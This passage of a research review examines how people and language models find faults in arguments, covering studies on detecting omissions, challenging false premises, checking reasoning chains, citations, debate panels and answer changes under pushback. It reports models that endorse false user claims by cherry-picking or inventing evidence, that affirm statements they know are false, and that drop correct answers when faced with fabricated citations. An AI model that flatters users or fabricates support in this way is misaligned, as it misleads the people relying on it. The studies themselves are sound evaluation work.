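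The condition also restricts honest provers. Someone who wanted to show that a different number was prime could not do it by listing 1,000 empty ranges; they would need a more robust argument. Long chains of joint premises tend to be fragile because small doubts about each premise add up. A conclusion with several independent supports is less sensitive, since a small error in one has little effect on the conclusion. But some true conclusions may have no argument of that kind, and the proof does not establish how common they are.

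## What experiments show about finding and answering each attack

Cross-examination works only if critics find the faults in bad arguments and arguers can answer bad objections to good ones. An experimenter could learn which attacks are hardest to make by planting a fault in a premise, a step or the cited evidence of the same argument and counting how often critics find each kind. None of the experiments below does this. Cramer and Guillaume gave people ready-made attacks to classify, and Giovannelli and Kent varied the judge instead of the attack. The others mostly test one kind of fault each, with different participants and measures, so a higher success rate in one does not show that its fault is easier to find.

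### Objecting to statements and to links

*The Cognitive Processes in Informal Reasoning* (Shaw, 1996) reports two experiments in which people evaluated arguments from newspaper and magazine editorials. Participants were more likely to object to the truth of a premise or conclusion than to the strength of the link between them, and they were also better and faster at objecting to truth. So readers seem to find undermining and rebutting easier than undercutting.

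One explanation is that premises and conclusions are written on the page, whereas readers have to work out the link between them. Shaw's other results fit this explanation. People objected to the link more often after rating how well the premises supported the conclusion, and those who had identified the premises and conclusion were better at formulating such objections. But rating how believable the statements were also helped, even though that task directs attention away from the link. Perhaps any exercise that makes readers break an argument into its parts is useful.

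Editorials may also contain more doubtful statements than bad inferences, in which case readers were right to object to statements more often. Shaw would have needed to use arguments with known faults to rule this out.

For *The Skills of Argument* (1991), the psychologist Deanna Kuhn interviewed 160 people aged 14 to 69 about why prisoners return to crime, why children fail at school and what causes unemployment. She asked them what someone who disagreed might say to show that their theory was wrong. Some people only offered a different theory. A man who blames reoffending on poverty might say that his opponent would blame drugs. That does not attack his reasons, and it may not even contradict his conclusion, since both causes could operate. Only 16% of the participants consistently gave genuine evidence for their own theories, while many others just described the theory in more detail.

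Education for Thinking's *Performance levels in citing epistemic strengths and weaknesses of arguments* summarises later work by Kuhn and Felton, in which students from their early teens to graduate school commented on explanations and on evidence. The table gives the lowest and highest percentages among the groups.

| What the students pointed out | Example | Lowest group | Highest group |
|---|---|---|---|
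| Strength of an explanation | "It gives a reason" | 30% | 60% |
| Strength of evidence | "It's something that really happened" | 11% | 76% |
| Weakness of an explanation | "It's only a theory" | 0% | 26% |
| Weakness of evidence | "It doesn't say why" | 2% | 10% |

Students noticed strengths far more often than weaknesses. The weakness in the last row is that evidence can establish that something happened without explaining it, so the row does not show that students would overlook a biased source or a small sample.

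### Omissions, contradictions and inventions

The nearest thing here to a direct comparison of faults is an experiment by Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?* They started with 400 moral scenarios, each a picture with a short text, and had a model explain step by step whether the behaviour was acceptable. They left some explanations intact and put one of three faults into the others:

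- An omission left out an important premise or step.
- A contradiction made the explanation conflict with itself, or reach a conclusion that its steps did not support.
- A hallucination added a detail that was not in the picture or text.

Each of 800 online participants read one explanation and said whether it contained "a factual or logical error". They then rated, from 1 to 7, how much they agreed with the model's verdict and how much they would trust the model with similar judgments. Six models also looked for the faults.

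| Explanation | People who reported an error | Range among the six models | Agreement | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 15.5% | – | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Omission | 39.4% | 30–68% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 70–94% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Hallucination | 66.3% | 50–88% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

When there was no error, 15.5% of people still reported one. Omissions raised that rate by only 24 percentage points, compared with more than 50 for the other two faults. Park and colleagues suggest that readers can point to a contradiction or an invented detail, but can notice an omission only by thinking of what should be there.

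These categories do not match the three attacks. Someone who spots a hallucination can undermine a premise, but "contradiction" covers both inconsistent statements and bad inferences. An omission may leave a gap in the reasoning or just an unstated premise that everyone accepts. Park and colleagues concede that some readers may have found the missing step too obvious to mention. The wording of the question makes this worse, because a reader could notice that the model had skipped a step and still truthfully answer that she saw no factual or logical error.

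The models' results also depended on the prompt. The checker caught 31% of omissions with a general prompt and 79% with one that described the kinds of error. It wrongly flagged 20% of intact explanations in both cases. A prompt aimed at omissions raised the detection rate to 90%, but the checker also flagged half of the intact explanations. If half of all explanations had omissions, about 80% of the flags would be correct with the prompt that described kinds of error, compared with 64% with the prompt aimed at omissions. A critic who asks what an explanation has left out will therefore find more real gaps but also report more that aren't there.

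Readers who overlooked a fault in an explanation agreed with its verdict about as much as readers of intact explanations did (4.08 against 4.21), while those who noticed one agreed less (3.30). Park and colleagues did not assign people to notice faults, so some readers may have looked harder because they disagreed with the verdict. They did assign the explanation's tone, and 40.5% of readers reported an error when it used words such as "definitely" and "obvious", compared with 50.4% when it used words such as "might" and "perhaps". The confident wording did not increase agreement with the verdict or trust in the model.

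Park and colleagues report that omissions are also the most common fault in ordinary model explanations, which would matter a great deal if true. But their figures are hard to reconcile. They say omissions account for roughly 56% to 68% of the explanations they examined, but they put the overall error rate of GPT-5.2, one of the six models, at 23%. The larger figures may be shares of the faulty explanations only.

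### False premises in a question

A model also has to examine premises when the user supplies them. Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, collected about 13,000 claims on health, science and general knowledge, some true and some false, and turned each into requests that took the claim for granted to different degrees. Applied to line 3 of the working-from-home argument, their five levels would look something like this:

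1. Are programmers more productive at home?
2. I think programmers are more productive at home. Is that right?
3. What does the research showing that programmers are more productive at home say?
4. Write a report on why programmers are more productive at home.
5. I need a report, with citations, proving that programmers are more productive at home.

The experiment covered six models, including GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with reasoning on and with it off or reduced. Another model judged whether each response agreed with the claim, disagreed with it or stayed neutral. With reasoning on, the models failed to challenge 26% to 42% of the false claims on average. At the strongest level, they failed to challenge 37% to 70%.

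"Failed to challenge" includes neutral answers, so the model did not endorse a falsehood in every such case. The last two levels also change the task. Someone who asks for a report supporting a claim may be preparing for a debate, and a model that writes the report may have detected the false premise. It should still warn the user, but the figures combine failing to detect a false premise with detecting it and not mentioning it.

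Reasoning improved overall accuracy by 2% to 11%. Qwen 3 8B's gain came partly from disagreeing more often, since it rejected more false claims (67% instead of 55%) but got fewer true ones right (70% instead of 77%). Gemini 2.5 Flash improved on both true and false claims, but its accuracy on partly true claims fell from 18.5% to 5% because it gave neutral answers less often.

Sathyanathan and colleagues read 240 responses in which two of the models had supported a false claim, and the reasoning that preceded them. The models had expressed uncertainty in 57% of cases. In most of those, they made a small factual mistake while gathering support for the claim and then built on it. In 43% of the 240 cases, they selected favourable facts, left out contrary ones or misrepresented the facts. In about 12%, they invented evidence, almost always when the user had asked for a report. Asking for evidence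 can therefore produce worse evidence if the person asking has already decided what it should prove.

#### Knowing and saying

A model may leave a false premise unchallenged because it can't identify the premise as false, or it may be able to and still not object. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) separated these possibilities by presenting seven models with the same false statements in two ways. Some prompts asked directly whether a statement was true. Others were written as if by a student or professor who mentioned the statement while asking for reading suggestions. The study used prompts in English, German, Chinese, Hindi and Yoruba.

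The models generally objected less often when the user wanted reading suggestions. They objected in 65% of those responses, and less often if the user attributed the statement to a textbook than to a friend. The statement was equally false in both cases, and a model that can recognise this when asked directly does not need to rely on the source, even though it is reasonable to trust a textbook more. *Don't Take the Premise for Granted* (Li et al., 2025) tested 15 models on problems with faulty premises and likewise found that most relied on an explicit instruction to look for errors.

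When the models in *Pushback in a Haystack* did object, the objection was easy to miss. The responses averaged 47 lines, and the objection took up two or three of them. In 29% of all responses to requests for reading, the model objected to the statement but also praised or confirmed it, often with the praise first.

The researchers then tested whether readers noticed, using 300 speakers of English, German or Chinese. Each rated the accuracy of five false statements before and after reading a model's response. Among English and German speakers, only responses that plainly called the statement false reliably lowered the ratings. Even after reading these, they rated the statements inaccurate less than half the time (47% in English and 44% in German). When the model objected only indirectly, for instance by calling a statement an oversimplification, they rated it inaccurate 29% of the time in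 both languages.

Among Chinese speakers, beliefs changed significantly only after responses that began with affirmation and then objected indirectly. This may reflect a different way of reading criticism, but it may also be chance, because dividing 300 people among three languages and four kinds of response leaves about 25 in each group.

When the researchers made the model begin its response with "Wait a minute", it objected to false statements more often, in some cases as often as when they asked it directly whether the statement was true. It sometimes also objected more often to true statements.

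### Finding a bad step in a long chain

The explanations in Park and colleagues' experiment were short enough to read in one go, but models that reason at length can produce hundreds of sentences for one problem. *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether software could find the errors in 13 such texts. Ten annotators labelled the 1,171 sentences that made a checkable claim, including those with mistakes the model later corrected.

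Chen and colleagues built a system with two parts. One searches the web for evidence about factual claims, and the other translates each inference into formal logic and has a program check whether the conclusion follows. They compared the system with GPT-5 using two prompts from earlier benchmarks.

| Method | Share of the real errors it found | Share of its reports that were correct |
|---|---|---|
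| GPT-5, BIG-Bench prompt | 66% | 43% |
| GPT-5, DeltaBench prompt | 4% | 5% |
| Fact-checking and formal logic | 80% | 31% |

The first two rows come from the same model, so its success depended heavily on the prompt. The DeltaBench prompt was at a disadvantage because Chen and colleagues had to adapt it from whole sections of text to single sentences.

Chen and colleagues chose to find as many errors as possible and accept more false alarms, reasoning that a person can dismiss a false alarm more quickly than she can search the whole text. Two features of their system probably add to the false alarms. Its logic checker rejects any step that relies on an unstated assumption, however small, so a defeasible step always fails, even when it is reasonable. The fact-checker reports an error both when sources contradict a claim and when it finds no sources, so it treats an unsupported premise as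 a false one.

Some of the 16 people who tried the system noticed this kind of problem and asked it to distinguish "evidence missing" from "evidence contradicting". Missing evidence would call for a request for support, while contradicting evidence would call for an undermining attack.

One participant also found that a model had come to treat a guess as fact by the time it reached its answer, a pattern that critics of long arguments should look for. While trying to answer a question about baseball, the model recalled a player's statistics but expressed uncertainty about them. Later steps used the same figures without the doubt, though the model had found no further evidence. Checking only whether each step followed from the one before would not reveal this, because the fault lay in how much confidence the model had in the first statement.

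Chen and colleagues do not report separate detection rates for factual and logical errors in their main results. With 13 texts, such rates would be rough, but they would give some evidence about whether premises or steps are harder to check.

### Questions that could challenge an argument

The experiments on critical questions set a different task. Instead of reporting that an argument has a fault, the critic has to ask something that might reveal one. Calvo Figueras and Agerri collected 4,976 questions about 220 passages from political debates, online discussions of airline policy and similar sources. Journalists and fact-checkers sorted them by asking whether the answer could challenge an argument in the passage:

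- A question is useful if its answer could potentially do so (61% of the questions).
- It is unhelpful if it is a valid question but its answer is unlikely to do so (23%).
- It is invalid if it cannot do so, for example because it is unrelated to the passage or so general that it would fit any text (16%).

The annotators agreed only moderately, scoring 0.54 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This is unsurprising, because whether an answer is "likely" to challenge an argument depends on what the annotator expects the answer to be. Nobody answered the questions, so a question could count as useful even if it had a satisfactory answer.

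Language models could not do the sorting when Calvo Figueras and Agerri gave them the same guidelines, and none reached an agreement above 0.1 with the human labels. It worked better to give a model the questions people had already labelled, have it find the one closest in meaning to each new question, and copy that label.

They then had 11 models from 2024 and 2025 write three questions for each of 34 passages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with an average of 57% of its questions being useful. This is probably an underestimate, because questions that resembled none of the labelled ones counted as not useful. The models also tended to repeat themselves. Half of the questions from two Qwen models were about either how a speaker dealt with some related matter or what evidence the speaker had for a claim. Anyone can ask for evidence for any claim, so doing so takes little understanding of the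 argument. Picking a claim that needs evidence and lacks it takes skill, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did this better than the Qwen models.

#### The shared task

In 2025, Calvo Figueras, Agerri and others ran a competition on the same problem, in which human judges labelled the questions that the automatic method could not match. The winning entry, described in *ELLIS Alicante at CQs-Gen 2025* (Favero, Frases and colleagues, 2025), used one model to write several questions and another to choose the best three. It scored 67.6%. The automatic method had given the team's three entries between 36% and 50%, so the human labels raised the winning entry's score by at least 17 percentage points.

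Favero and colleagues also tested whether argumentation schemes such as Walton's help. With the relevant schemes and their standard questions in the prompt, 56.5% of the final questions were useful, compared with 57.7% without them. When the second model could choose from questions written with and without schemes, the figure rose to 62.4%, and 81% of the questions it chose had been written with schemes. The gain is small, given that a similar setup varied by about three percentage points between runs. It suggests that standard questions are more useful as a supplement to a critic's own ideas than as a replacement.

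Choosing useful questions was harder than writing them. When the second model picked three questions from eight, 59.3% were useful, barely more than the 55.9% from picking at random. A perfect judge would have reached 93.5%, which means the first model had nearly always written three useful questions. People who use a model to prepare a cross-examination might do better to ask for a long list and choose from it themselves.

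### Whether the evidence supports the claim

Kevin Wu and colleagues (2025), in *An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references*, checked whether the sources that models cite for medical answers support those answers. They tested seven models on 800 questions and found that between 50% and 90% of the responses were not fully supported by the sources they cited. Even when GPT-4o could search the web, its sources did not support about 30% of its individual statements.

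These failures are grounds for an evidence attack, but they do not show that 30% of the medical advice was wrong, because a model can state a well-known fact and cite the wrong page for it. The figures also come from models that are now well over a year old, and this kind of check does not test whether the sources themselves are reliable.

#### A critic who cannot see the source

Sometimes the passage itself is wrong. In *When to Trust Context*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025) gave models a question and a passage containing the answer, but altered the answer in some of the passages. They wanted models to accept the true passages and reject the altered ones. In one example, altered versions of a passage about a small Iranian village gave the year of a census as 1966 or 2106 instead of 2006.

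They first tried an ordinary debate, in which one debater defended the answer from the passage, another defended the answer from the model's memory, and a judge chose between them. With GPT-4o, the length of the debate mattered:

| Method | Correct with a true passage | Correct with an altered passage |
|---|---|---|
| No debate | 99% | 42% |
| Debate, one round | 70% | 57% |
| Debate, five rounds | 96% | 45% |
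| Zhou and colleagues' method | 95% | 55% |

After one round, the judge distrusted passages in general. After five rounds, it again trusted most of them, including many that were wrong. The extra rounds did more to make the judge willing to believe passages than to improve its ability to tell true ones from false ones.

In the last row's method, the critic cannot see the passage and has to argue from memory. The system uses the model's remembered answer only if the judge rejects the passage and the model was very confident in that answer beforehand. If the judge rejects the passage and the model was not confident, the system gives no answer. This method did best overall with GPT-4o, but with Claude 3.7 Sonnet it was right less often overall than a simple debate among several models (70% against 73%). Zhou and colleagues changed both what the critic could see and how the system chose its answer,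 so the comparison does not show how much hiding the passage from the critic contributed.

A critic in this position can say that the passage conflicts with what she remembers, which is a rebutting attack, but she cannot object to how the passage reached its figure. If she remembers nothing about the village, she can object only if the date is absurd, such as 2106.

#### Debaters who share their evidence

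In *More Debate, Same Evidence*, Ji (2026) gave three copies of GPT-5.5 the same evidence and had them decide whether it supported a claim. One was told to look for faults, one to defend the claim and one to check the details as a subject expert. Each gave a verdict, read the others' arguments and could then change its verdict. A fixed rule then combined the verdicts. The table compares the panel with a single model, GPT-5 mini.

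| Material | Single model | Panel | Difference in points | Clearly more than chance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia facts with subtle changes | 76.8% | 85.3% | +8.5 | Yes |
| Four claims that must all be supported | 48.5% | 50.5% | +2.0 | Yes |
| Answers that models wrote from retrieved texts | 63.8% | 65.8% | +2.0 | No |
| Answers to questions | 82.4% | 82.9% | +0.5 | No |
| Claims from Wikipedia articles | 82.8% | 80.9% | −2.0 | No |
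| Scientific claims | 81.3% | 76.9% | −4.4 | Yes |

As Ji acknowledges, these differences do not measure the effect of debate, because the panel did not use the same model as the single-model baseline. When Ji compared the panel with a stronger single model, the large gain in the first row became a loss of about one point.

The gain in the second row is also less impressive than it looks. Half of the examples were supported, so a judge that always answered "not supported" would score 50%. The panel came close to doing this, recognising only 3.8% of the cases in which the evidence supported all four claims.

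The panel's second-round arguments added little to what the debaters had already said. Ji measured how far each one differed in meaning from the whole first round, with 0 meaning no difference, and the median was 0.07. The debaters' confidence in the second round closely followed their confidence in the first but had almost no relation to whether they were right. Rewriting their instructions did not help much. In a test on 120 new examples, the panel got 49 wrong under every version of the instructions that Ji tried.

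Ji concludes that debaters who share a model and a set of evidence can become stricter or more lenient without learning anything new. This fits Zhou and colleagues' finding that longer debates made the judge more lenient towards all passages. But on the claims from Wikipedia articles, debaters who could see the earlier discussion scored higher than those who could not (83.6% compared with 78.8%). A second reader can point out a sentence that the first overlooked, even if both had it in front of them, but she cannot supply a trial that neither has read. The manager would need such a trial to learn whether home working suits programmers.

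### Keeping a correct answer under challenge

Cross-examination depends on how the arguer responds as well as on whether the critic finds a fault. If an arguer withdraws every statement that someone questions, the critic can't tell which ones were weak. Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues (2025) measured this tendency in *SycEval* by asking ChatGPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro mathematical and medical questions and then telling the models that their answers were wrong.

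The models changed their answers when challenged in 58% of cases. They replaced a wrong answer with a right one, as a good respondent should, in 44% of all cases, and abandoned a right answer in 15%. The overall rate is therefore a poor measure of how well a model handles challenges, because a model that never changed its answers would score better while correcting none of its mistakes.

The experiment used four types of challenge: a plain statement that the answer was wrong, a claim to expertise, a justification, and a justification with an invented citation and abstract. Plain statements were the best at getting models to correct their mistakes, while challenges with citations most often led them to abandon correct answers. The models were apparently influenced by what looked like evidence, though they could not check it. All four challenges were rebutting attacks with different kinds of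 support, since each denied the model's conclusion, so the experiment does not show whether a model is more likely to give way when a critic questions a premise or a step.

The models in *SycEval* date from 2024, and current ones may resist challenges better. The manager can run a similar test by challenging a statement she knows to be correct. If the model withdraws it as readily as it withdrew line 2, the withdrawal of line 2 is weaker evidence of an error than she thought.

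#### Why talking may not help on average

If debaters give up right answers as well as wrong ones, the two effects may cancel out. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) prove that debate alone does not change a debater's expected chance of being correct in their mathematical model.

An example with marbles shows why. Suppose that each of three debaters has a bag of ten marbles, six marked "right" and four marked "wrong". Each draws one at random, announces it as her answer and puts it back. Everyone then adds a marble to her own bag for each of the three answers announced. On average, 1.8 of the three answers are right, so after a round of debate a bag contains on average 7.8 "right" marbles out of 13:

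(6 + 3 × 0.6)/13 = 0.6.

Each debater starts with a 60% chance of being right. The group may drift towards the right or wrong answer in any one debate, but the average across debates stays at 60% however many rounds they hold.

Voting, by contrast, does help. If the three debaters vote on their first answers, the majority is right 64.8% of the time. Adding a round of debate before the vote gives 64.6%, so the debate adds nothing. Choi and colleagues similarly found that, across seven benchmarks, voting accounted for most of the improvement that earlier researchers had credited to debate.

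The proof assumes that a wrong answer sways debaters as much as a right one. In the example, hearing either changes a bag by the same amount, and the reasons behind the answers have no effect. Irving, Christiano and Amodei hope that lies are harder to defend than to expose, which amounts to denying this assumption. If good objections move debaters more than bad ones do, the average will rise. Choi and colleagues show that debate works better when they change the rule so that debaters favour corrections, but someone then has to tell corrections from mistakes.
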